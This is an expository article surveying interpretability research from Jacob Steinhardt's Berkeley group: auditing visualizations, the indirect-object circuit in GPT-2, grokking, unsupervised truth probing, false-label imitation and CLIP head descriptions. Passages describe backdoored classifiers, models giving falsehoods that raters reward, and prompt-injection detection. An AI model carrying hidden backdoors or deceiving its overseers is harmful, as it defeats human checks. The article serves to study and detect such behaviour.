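# Interpretability research from Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley

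## Steinhardt's group and its first interpretability papers, 2021 to early 2023

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. The procedure a network follows comes from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the data. The resulting program works, but people cannot read it. Two networks with the same test score can still behave quite differently in use. For instance, one may contain a backdoor, which makes it misclassify any image that includes a hidden trigger.

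Jacob Steinhardt, an associate professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, runs a research group there that works on interpretability among other problems. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt* page, he is also co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit lab. He earlier took a doctorate at Stanford and did a postdoc at OpenAI, according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* biography. ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob* page lists 80 publications, many of them on benchmarks, robustness to attack, or the economics of recommender systems. In one of the earliest on the internals of networks, from 2021, Frances Ding, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Steinhardt examined measures of how similar two networks' internal representations are. They argued that such a measure should give a large distance when the representations function differently. The group next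 applied the same requirement to visualizations of networks.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the work below concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector starts a running sum at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back, so the final value is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers. A last step, the unembedding, converts the final value into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns it.

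A layer has two parts, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. Each head "attends" to earlier positions, meaning that it computes how much weight to give each one, and copies information from them into the stream at the current position. The MLP then processes each position separately, using units called neurons. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

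The activations of a network are the numbers that these parts produce while it processes an input. Researchers can read information from activations with a probe, a small model, often just a weighted sum, trained to predict some property such as whether a sentence is true. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Showing that requires intervening in the network's computation. Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what changes. The crudest method is to set the component's output to zero, which can disrupt later parts that rely on its usual output. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs removes only what varies from one input to the next. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can also isolate a component's direct effect, which is what it adds straight to the final output, excluding its influence on later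 components.

### Testing pictures of networks

Researchers often study image classifiers by making pictures from them. Feature attributions colour the pixels that matter for a prediction, and feature visualizations synthesize an image that shows what a layer responds to. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) planted faults in networks to test whether such pictures would look different when something was wrong. Denain led the work at Berkeley.

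They took 12 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed used in training, and called these normal. Against them they set 24 anomalous versions. Some anomalies were stark and usually lowered the ordinary test score, such as training on noisy images. Others were subtle: six backdoored networks, four that had learned to rely on a class number printed in the corner of the image, three that had never seen one of the 1,000 classes, and one that had trained on photographs with blurred faces. For each picture $z$ of a suspect network, the anomaly score compares its distance from the 12 normal pictures $z_i$ with the distance of the normal pictures from each other:

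$$A = \frac{\text{average } d(z, z_i)}{\text{average } d(z_i, z_j)}$$

Here $d$ is a distance that roughly matches human judgements of similarity. A method detects a network if the network's average score over 50 images is higher than every normal network's.

All five methods they tried detected nearly all of the stark cases. None detected the blurred-face network or any of the three with a missing class. Results on the other subtle faults were mixed. Integrated Gradients, which attributes a prediction to pixels, detected all four networks that relied on the printed number but only one of the six with backdoors. Caricatures, the only feature visualization method of the five, detected all six networks with backdoors but only one of the four that relied on the printed number.

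Denain and Steinhardt then tested whether the score was higher on images where the faulty network behaves abnormally. They measured the probability that a random abnormal image scores above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only 31% of the results exceeded 0.7, and 54% lay between 0.4 and 0.6. The attribution methods did find the backdoor triggers almost perfectly (0.94 or better), even though one of them, Integrated Gradients, had mostly failed to flag the same networks as faulty.

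The failures are more informative than the successes because the test was easy. Real networks differ in much more than their random seed, and half of the backdoors came from poisoning 30% to 50% of the training data, which no careful attacker would do. The method also needs a set of normal networks for comparison, which does not exist for a new and larger model. Denain and Steinhardt left open how to define an anomaly without such a set.

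### Two reconstructed algorithms

If pictures are unreliable, researchers can instead try to work out the model's computation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using a general-purpose language model that others had trained. Kevin Wang led the project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization; Steinhardt was affiliated with both Redwood and Berkeley.

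Wang and colleagues studied a narrow behaviour in GPT-2 small: completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. They looked for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that accounts for this behaviour.

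They worked backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but along one chosen path, say from a single head directly to the logits, they substituted the activations from a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, the path mattered. Then they repeated the search for the heads that feed the heads they had just found. The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes, and its core is easy to follow:

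- Duplicate-token heads, at the second "John", attend to the first one and mark that the name has occurred before. Induction heads do the same job by another route.
- S-inhibition heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John". The signal consists more of the position of the first "John" than of the name itself.
- Name-mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

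Wang and colleagues unexpectedly found that two heads pushed against the right answer, and that ablating all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads that had not been doing the name movers' work took it over. The researchers guessed that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had made the model robust in this way, but they did not test this.

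Backup heads make it hard to say when a circuit is complete. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, but a smaller circuit without the backup heads did about as well. Wang and colleagues therefore used a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did for random sets of heads, but a greedy search for the worst case found sets where the gap between their logit differences was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). The circuit was therefore still missing something important. The MLPs are one candidate, since the study did not analyse them and the model failed at the task when all the MLPs after the first layer were removed.

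The circuit suggested a way to make GPT-2 small fail. Because the circuit works by detecting duplicate names, a sentence that repeats both names should disrupt it. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John". Wang and colleagues conceded that one could have found such examples without the circuit. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task to study where GPT-2 small goes wrong.

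*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reached a fuller answer by studying a much smaller network, a one-layer transformer that learns addition modulo 113. In this task, the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, did most of the work. Lawrence Chan and Steinhardt were at Berkeley. Steinhardt's contributions were editing and suggesting the idea of progress measures, which is explained below.

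The puzzle was why the network learned to generalize so late and so suddenly, a phenomenon called grokking. The network was trained on 30% of all possible pairs and soon got every one of them right, but it kept failing on the rest for thousands of passes through the data. Then, after about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%.

Nanda took the trained network apart and found trigonometry. It places each number on a circle, as an angle, and adds numbers by adding rotations. For a frequency $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the embedding turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. The attention heads and the MLP multiply and combine these by the identity from school

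$$\cos(\theta + \varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

with $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$, and by its counterpart for the sine. The result is the cosine and sine of the angle that belongs to $a+b$. The output weights then give each candidate answer $c$ a score close to

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Every cosine in the sum reaches its peak when $c$ is the right answer. With a single cosine, some wrong answers would score almost as high, but the network uses five frequencies ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and for wrong answers the five cosines largely cancel.

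The evidence for this is unusually strong. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything in the logits except the key frequencies, the network's error fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the MLP affects the output, the network did worse than random guessing.

Because they knew the finished algorithm, they could go back through training and measure how much of it the network had learned at each point. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a visible jump. Restricted loss is the error when only the key frequencies are kept. Excluded loss is the error on the training data when those frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend on them. The two measures divide training into three phases. The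 network memorizes the training data until about pass 1,400. The trigonometric circuit then forms gradually until about pass 9,400, though accuracy on unseen pairs hardly moves. That accuracy jumps in the last phase, up to about pass 14,000, as weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, removes the memorized answers.

Later research has qualified these findings but not overturned them. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work showing that transformers solve modular addition by one of two algorithms, called "Clock" and "Pizza", so two networks trained on the task may use different circuits. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still treats grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. It also notes a weakness of these measures, which is that researchers usually derive them from the finished network and then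 apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged such limits, writing that they could not predict when a jump would come, that their measures fitted one small task, and that the analysis took a great deal of manual effort.

### Looking for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) started instead with a property they wanted to find, and did not study the mechanism that produces it. Collin Burns of Berkeley and Haotian Ye of Peking University led the work as equal contributors, with Dan Klein and Steinhardt at Berkeley. A language model can output falsehoods because it imitates people's mistakes, or because human raters reward answers that only look right. If the model's activations still represent what is true, one could read the answer from them. But training a probe normally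 requires people to label examples as true or false, and Burns and colleagues were concerned with cases where people cannot tell.

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses logic in place of labels. Each yes-no question becomes a pair of statements: "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). The researchers record the activations for both and subtract the average of each group, so that the mere difference between the words "Yes" and "No" drops out. Then they train a probe that gives each statement a probability $p$ of being true, by minimizing the average over all pairs of

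$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term, for consistency, penalizes the probe when its probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to one. A probe could avoid this penalty by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term, for confidence, pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS reached an accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, after correcting for their bias towards particular answers, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model out of these averages because it had trained on most of the test material. CCS accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt as the accuracy of direct questioning did. The test closest to their purpose used a prompt that opened with wrongly answered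 questions. This prefix cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model held at 83.8%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prefix had little effect on most of the models, and a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect on UnifiedQA. The unfamiliar format, rather than the false content, may have caused the drop. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that actively deceives.

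The case for CCS rested on the claim that few features other than truth behave consistently under negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), a study from Google DeepMind and Google Research, showed that this claim is wrong. For any yes-or-no feature $h$ of the questions, with values 0 and 1, a probe that outputs $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ has zero loss, the lowest possible, because the two outputs always add up to one and one of them is always zero. A low loss therefore does not show that the probe has found truth rather than some other way of sorting the questions into two groups.

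Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test whether training finds such probes, which a proof that they exist does not show. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, the level of chance, and many of the CCS probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the random word. In a more natural version, the prompt mentioned that someone named Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes seemed to learn Alice's opinion, but they may have learned only whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer, and Farquhar and colleagues could not separate the two. They also found that CCS agrees closely with principal component analysis, a standard method that picks out the direction of greatest variation and ignores logical consistency. Burns and colleagues had reported 70.1% accuracy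 for that simpler method, barely below CCS, and had taken it as a sign that truth is a prominent feature, but that interpretation holds only where nothing else in the data is more prominent.

Probes trained with labels worked well throughout these experiments, which suggests that the activations contain the answer and that the difficulty is identifying it without labels. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) attributes the failures to datasets that do not isolate a single contrasting feature. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of CCS and newer techniques, some of which learn from labels on easy questions, and found none reliable. Most methods sorted politicians' statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

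### From the bottom up or from the top down

A 2024 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describes the two approaches as bottom-up and top-down, and classes the work of Burns and colleagues as top-down. Bottom-up research starts from individual components and reconstructs the computation. A skeptic can check its results, because a wrong account of the addition network would have failed when Nanda and colleagues deleted the other frequencies. But each result took a lot of work. The explanation of how a small model picks one of two names involved 26 heads and was still incomplete, and a preliminary look at the next larger GPT-2 already suggested more complicated behaviour. Top-down research starts from a concept or behaviour that people care about and looks for traces of it in whole layers or heads. This let Burns and colleagues cover ten ordinary datasets and six models in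 one paper, but researchers who work this way risk labelling a direction "truth" when it represents something else.

By early 2023 the group had contributed to both kinds of work. It could reverse-engineer more small circuits and hope to automate the labour, or it could study layers and heads on realistic tasks and use ablation to test questions that probing alone had left open. Its next studies, of language models that repeat false examples and of the image model CLIP, mostly took the second approach.

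## How language models come to repeat false examples, 2023 and after

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If a prompt lists several film reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and ends with an unlabeled review, the model will usually add a suitable label, although its weights have not changed. Researchers call this way of prompting few-shot prompting, and the model's ability to do the task in-context learning. Models also pick up mistakes in the examples. A programmer who prompts a model with insecure code, for instance, is more likely to get insecure code back.

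In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Danny Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt studied where in the network this imitation arises. Halawi and Denain led the work at Berkeley as equal contributors. The team conjectured that a model with false examples in its prompt represents the right answer internally but outputs the wrong one. Burns and colleagues had started from a similar idea when they searched activations for truth without labels. Halawi and colleagues went further by switching off parts of the model to see whether its answers improved.

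### Prompts in which every label is wrong

The experiments covered 14 text classification datasets, on subjects such as sentiment, hate speech and news topics, and a toy task called Unnatural, in which the model sorts words into vegetables, sports and animals. In the main condition, called permuted labels, every example was mislabeled according to a consistent rule. For instance, all vegetables might be labeled "sport", all sports "animal" and all animals "vegetable". Halawi and colleagues tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters, including three with extra training to follow instructions, and used up to 40 examples per prompt.

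They scored the answers by calibrated accuracy, because such models often favour one label whatever the input. In a two-class task, an answer counts as correct if the true label gets a higher probability than its median over the dataset. If a model gives "Positive" a median probability of 0.8, then for a positive review, a probability of 0.9 counts as correct and 0.7 counts as wrong.

With 40 examples in the prompt, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate when the labels were permuted than when they were correct. The drop was 15 points with random labels and 12 points when half the labels were correct. The model was following the false rule rather than making random errors. On tasks with more than two labels, it gave the wrong label that the rule prescribed about twice as often after 40 examples as at the start.

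### Where the predictions diverge

To see what a model would answer partway through its computation, Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's own final decoding step to the residual stream after an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at the last token, LayerNorm is a rescaling step and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The result is the same as setting the output of every later layer to zero.

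In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were true or false. It then diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer. In GPT-J this happened between layers 13 and 14 (of 28) on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept improving with correct examples but declined with false ones, so a model given false examples did better if stopped early. Halawi and colleagues found this effect, which they call overthinking, in all 11 models, including the instruction-tuned ones, though its size varied a lot. The table gives average accuracy with permuted labels for three models after the researchers removed either everything in the late layers or only one kind of component.

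| Model | Full model | Late layers removed | Only late attention heads removed | Only late MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, removing the attention heads after layer 16 helped as much as removing those layers entirely, while removing the MLPs had almost no effect. This fits Halawi and colleagues' explanation that the network determines whether an example's label is correct only around the critical layer, so only later heads can attend back to the example and pick up the error. But GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, barely improved with any of the removals, and its changes were all smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points.

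Even for GPT-J, the late layers explain only part of the drop in accuracy caused by false labels. With those layers removed, the model scored 64.0% with correct labels and 16 points lower with false ones, compared with a 28-point gap in the full model.

### Heads that copy false labels

Halawi and colleagues next looked for the attention heads responsible, using as a guide the induction heads described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it and makes the network more likely to output that token again. A false induction head would match words of the same class instead of identical tokens. At the word "beet", it would attend to the false labels that followed "tomato" and "garlic" and make the network more likely to repeat them.

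They ranked heads by a prefix-matching score. If $a_i$ is the attention that a head pays to the label of example $i$ when it processes the new input, and $C$ is the number of classes, the score is

$$PM = \sum_{\text{same class}} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}} a_i$$

Suppose that, in a task with three classes, a head puts 0.60 of its attention on the labels of same-class examples, 0.20 on the labels of examples from the other two classes, and the rest elsewhere. Its score is 0.60 − 0.20/2 = 0.50. The 0.20 is divided by two because it covers two classes, so a head that attended equally to all three would score zero.

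The scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers. Halawi and colleagues then took the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and set their outputs to zero. This reduced the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by 38.9% on average over the 14 datasets, and lowered accuracy with correct labels by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads had little effect. The result is more convincing because they chose the heads using only the toy task, so the same heads must matter across quite different tasks.

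The effect was weaker for other kinds of false prompt. The gap shrank by an average of 31% with random labels and 15% when half the labels were correct. In the half-correct condition, the gap widened on some datasets, by 20% on SICK (a test of whether one sentence follows from another) and by 5% on Ethos (hate speech).

A head can attend to false labels without promoting them, so Halawi and colleagues also applied the logit lens to each head's output. On the toy task, the five heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of five heads, the average was −0.04.

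Removing the heads left more than 60% of the gap. Some of what remained may come from heads with lower scores, since removing more of these helped further on the toy task. Setting the heads' outputs to zero, a crude form of ablation, may also have hidden part of the benefit. Halawi and colleagues suggested replacing the outputs with averages in future work.

### Does the model know the right answer?

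One objection is that permuted labels are not false. A prompt that consistently calls good films "Negative" could be read as redefining the word, and a model that adopts the new meaning has made no mistake. Halawi and colleagues tested a version of this objection by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one dataset of film reviews. If the model treated labels as arbitrary symbols, the results should have been the same. Accuracy again fell in the late layers, but in the earlier layers it never rose above chance with the letters, whereas it had with the real words. The middle layers therefore draw on the ordinary meaning of the labels. The test covered only one dataset, however, and it does not show which label should count as the correct answer to the prompt.

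Halawi and colleagues argued that a correct prediction in a middle layer is stronger evidence that a model knows the answer than an accurate probe is, because the logit lens uses only directions that the network itself uses to produce its output. Still, no real output comes from layer 16, and GPT-J's average accuracy of 47.7% is too low to say that it knows the answers. The effect also depended on the prompt. Accuracy rose and then fell for ten of 15 wordings of the film-review task but not for four others, and the last wording gave poor results even with correct examples.

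The logit lens also fails outright on some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in two of them, BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token. The reason is that layers may represent the same information differently, while the final decoding step expects the format of the last layer. Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI led this work, with Halawi and Steinhardt among the co-authors. Their remedy was to learn a translation for each layer:

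$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Belrose and colleagues fitted the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ on ordinary text to bring the tuned lens's output as close as possible to the model's own final prediction. The fitting did not use correct answers, so the lens was not trained to extract knowledge that the model does not use. With it, they found overthinking in three models where the logit lens had not worked. Accuracy in these models reached a modest peak of roughly 0.40 to 0.45, then fell to chance.

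They also used the layer-by-layer predictions to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input. Detection was nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. A simpler method, which measures how unusual the activations in the middle layer are, did at least as well on all but one.

Evidence from newer models is mixed. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", and then a description of a dog. Accuracy fell to 12% or less in six models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens showed nearly 100% accuracy in layers 9 to 11 and zero by layer 14. This is consistent with overthinking, but Liu scored only the dog descriptions, so a lens biased towards "dog" in those layers regardless of the input would produce the same result. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports a test for the same pattern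 in prompts where the user states a wrong opinion. The test found no separate point at which late layers overrode an earlier answer in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the three models studied.

### Which heads learn from examples

Steinhardt returned to attention heads with Kayo Yin, also at Berkeley. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task as a whole, such as "give the capital of this country". To identify function-vector heads, they gave a model examples with shuffled labels, replaced one head's output with its average from correctly labeled prompts, and measured how much this helped the model find the right answer.

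Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models and 45 tasks, this time ablating heads by replacing their outputs with averages. Removing either induction heads or function-vector heads at first reduced few-shot accuracy, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. When they removed induction heads and spared the strongest function-vector heads, accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell no more than when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy severely. Earlier studies had probably credited induction heads with the effects of heads that scored high on both measures. Many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads earlier in training, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head.

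They did not test false examples, but their result is a reason to be cautious about the name "false induction heads". Halawi and colleagues chose the five heads mainly by where the heads attend, and some of them may also carry a more general representation of the task.

More detailed work supports the core of the 2023 description but finds that many more heads are involved. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters classify sentences with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example into the activations at its label. At the new input, about ninety later heads attend to labels whose stored class matches and copy them. Gao and Gao call these "induction heads keyed on a class", which is close to what the prefix-matching score was designed to find. No single head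 adds more than 0.2 to the answer's logit, so a typical effect of 1.3 requires at least seven. If GPT-J works in a similar way, this would help explain why removing five heads left most of the gap.

When the labels were real words, the examples still exerted their influence through the same kinds of heads, while the words' meaning exerted its influence from outside the circuit. This agrees with the test that used "A" and "B" as labels, where the middle layers did well only if the labels were meaningful.

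The heads that copy false labels may therefore be the ones that let a model learn anything new from a prompt. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, showed how much harm removing such heads could do. They gave the model Gemma-2 sums like "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and after 16 examples it added one to every result with 86% accuracy. When they replaced the outputs of six late heads with those from ordinary sums, accuracy on the new rule dropped to zero and the model did ordinary addition perfectly again. This change helps only if the user wanted ordinary addition. Removing heads did little harm in the 2023 experiments, probably because a model can already classify sentiment or topic with little help from correct examples.

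### A single false example, or a whole false theory

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) corrupted just one example per prompt, a more realistic case than 40 wrong labels in a row. The models had to infer a rule, such as which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for, that they could only guess without examples. One bad example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58, and it still lowered accuracy alongside seven correct ones. When the bad example changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the new answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time.

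Jiao and colleagues saw the two rules compete inside the models. Probes detected both rules in the early and middle layers, and the logit lens showed confidence in both rising together only in the late layers. There was no early correct answer that later layers overrode, presumably because the models had no prior knowledge to draw on. Removing up to ten attention heads improved performance by as much as 11% in relative terms, but by less than 2% in Qwen3-4B.

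Prior knowledge resists false examples, at least for a while. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, flipped the labels in prompts for eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight examples, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews was 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones, so the model followed the false rule only about half the time. Krishna Kumar concluded that small models cannot learn to reverse the meaning of a label, citing an "override rate" of exactly zero. But that rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite. A single flipped example had lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on such tasks, and Krishna Kumar did not test more than eight.

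Much larger models still have this problem. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts around 700 pseudoscientific theories, each with several worked examples and hints such as that the theory was someone's personal idea. Each prompt ended with a question asking for the real answer. Among answers that matched either reality or the theory, 55% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 14% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's matched reality, with four other recent models in between. In the Qwen3 family, this share fell slightly, from 27.6% for the smallest model to 24.1% for one over twenty times its size. Removing the worked examples raised the share by 30 points on average, compared with 8 for removing the statement of the theory.

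Li and colleagues also looked for a cause inside Qwen3-4B and found MLP neurons in the last layers that favoured the false answer, but resetting 50 of them barely changed the model's preference. It worked better to train models further on pairs of prompts in which the same kind of examples applied to the question in one prompt but not in the other. This raised the share of realistic answers by 9 points on average, and the models became better at learning from correct examples.

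## Describing the parts of an image model in words, 2023 to 2025

Halawi and colleagues decided in advance what kind of attention head they were looking for and scored every head by how well it fitted. To learn what a head does without such a guess, researchers need a way to turn its output into a description. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, all at Berkeley, found a way to do this for CLIP, a model that represents pictures and sentences in the same space.

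CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Both output vectors of the same length (768 numbers in the version called ViT-L). Training uses images from the web with their captions. It pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption towards the same direction and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

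$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here $u$ is the image's vector, $v$ is the text's, and $u \cdot v$ is their dot product. CLIP can classify photographs without further training. A user encodes one sentence per class, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and picks the sentence whose vector is closest to the image's. Most of the experiments below measure how well this works on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

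### An image's vector as a sum

The image encoders in the study are vision transformers. They cut the picture into patches, treat each patch as a token, and add one extra token, the class token. The final value of the residual stream at the class token, multiplied by a matrix $P$, is the image's vector. Since the stream is a running sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term, the vector splits up by layer:

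$$u = P z^0 + \sum_l P a^l + \sum_l P m^l$$

Here $z^0$ is the starting value at the class token, and $a^l$ and $m^l$ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $l$ add there. The attention terms split further, because each head adds up information from all positions:

$$P a^l = \sum_h \sum_i c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W^{l,h} z_i^{l-1}$$

The weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is how much head $h$ attends to position $i$, $z_i^{l-1}$ is the content of the stream there, and $W^{l,h}$ is the head's own matrix. So $c_{i,l,h}$ is the direct effect of one patch through one head. (The model also rescales its vectors along the way. Gandelsman and colleagues took the scale from the actual run and folded it into $P$.)

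Each of these terms is a vector in the shared space, and the dot product of a sum with another vector is the sum of the terms' dot products with it. A term's dot product with the vector for "a photo of a dog" is therefore exactly what that term adds to the image's match with the sentence, before dividing by the vectors' lengths. Training only matched whole images with texts, so the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a single term means anything, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

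The first experiments identified which parts of the model to describe. Replacing the direct effects of all MLPs with their averages lowered ViT-L's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%, and lowered the accuracy of a smaller model, ViT-B, by about three points. Averaging out the direct effects of the attention layers also made little difference until the last four, where accuracy collapsed. The MLPs still matter indirectly, because they affect the input to the late heads. This left the heads in the last four layers to describe, which number 64 in ViT-L, at 16 per layer.

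### TextSpan

For each head, Gandelsman and colleagues wanted a short list of texts whose directions account for as much as possible of the variation in the head's output. Principal component analysis would find the best directions, but they would have no names. TextSpan considers only the directions of texts from a fixed pool, and picks them one at a time:

1. Run many images through the model and record the head's output for each.
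2. For every text in the pool, take the dot product with each output and compute the variance of the results.
3. Add the text with the highest variance to the list.
4. Remove that text's direction from all the outputs and all the other texts, and return to step 2.

Suppose the space has only two dimensions and a head's outputs for four images are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The pool contains "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.8, 0.6) and "round" at (0, 1). The dot products with "red" are 2, −2, 0 and 0, so their variance is 2. The variance is 1.46 for "crimson" and 0.5 for "round", so TextSpan chooses "red". It then removes that direction, which sets every first coordinate to zero. "Crimson" becomes (0, 0.6) and "round" is unchanged, so their variances are now 0.18 and 0.5. TextSpan chooses "round" second, although "crimson" had the higher variance in the first round. Without the removal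 step, the list would fill up with near-synonyms.

The main pool held 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. The table shows the first three texts for four of ViT-L's heads, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

| Head | First three texts | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" | Shapes |
| Layer 23, head 10 | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "An image of the number 3" | Counting |
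| Layer 22, head 8 | "A photo with the letter V", then F and D | Letters |
| Layer 21, head 4 | "An image with dogs", "A picture of a bridge", "A photo with the letter R" | Unclear |

To test whether the lists capture what matters, the researchers kept only the part of each late head's output that lies along its 60 texts and replaced everything else in the image's vector with averages. Accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a head in ViT-L works internally with vectors of 64 numbers. Its output can therefore vary in at most 64 directions, and 60 different texts cover nearly all of them whatever their content. The descriptions also did better than both common English words and random directions at every list length from 10 to 60, which is stronger evidence.

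### Removing the background and finding the object

Gandelsman and colleagues then used the labels to repair a known fault in how models classify Waterbirds, a test set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to rely on the background, so they do badly on waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. The researchers read through the lists, marked the heads that seemed to encode location, and replaced those heads' direct effects with averages. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result.

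| Model | Unchanged | Best of five random removals | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

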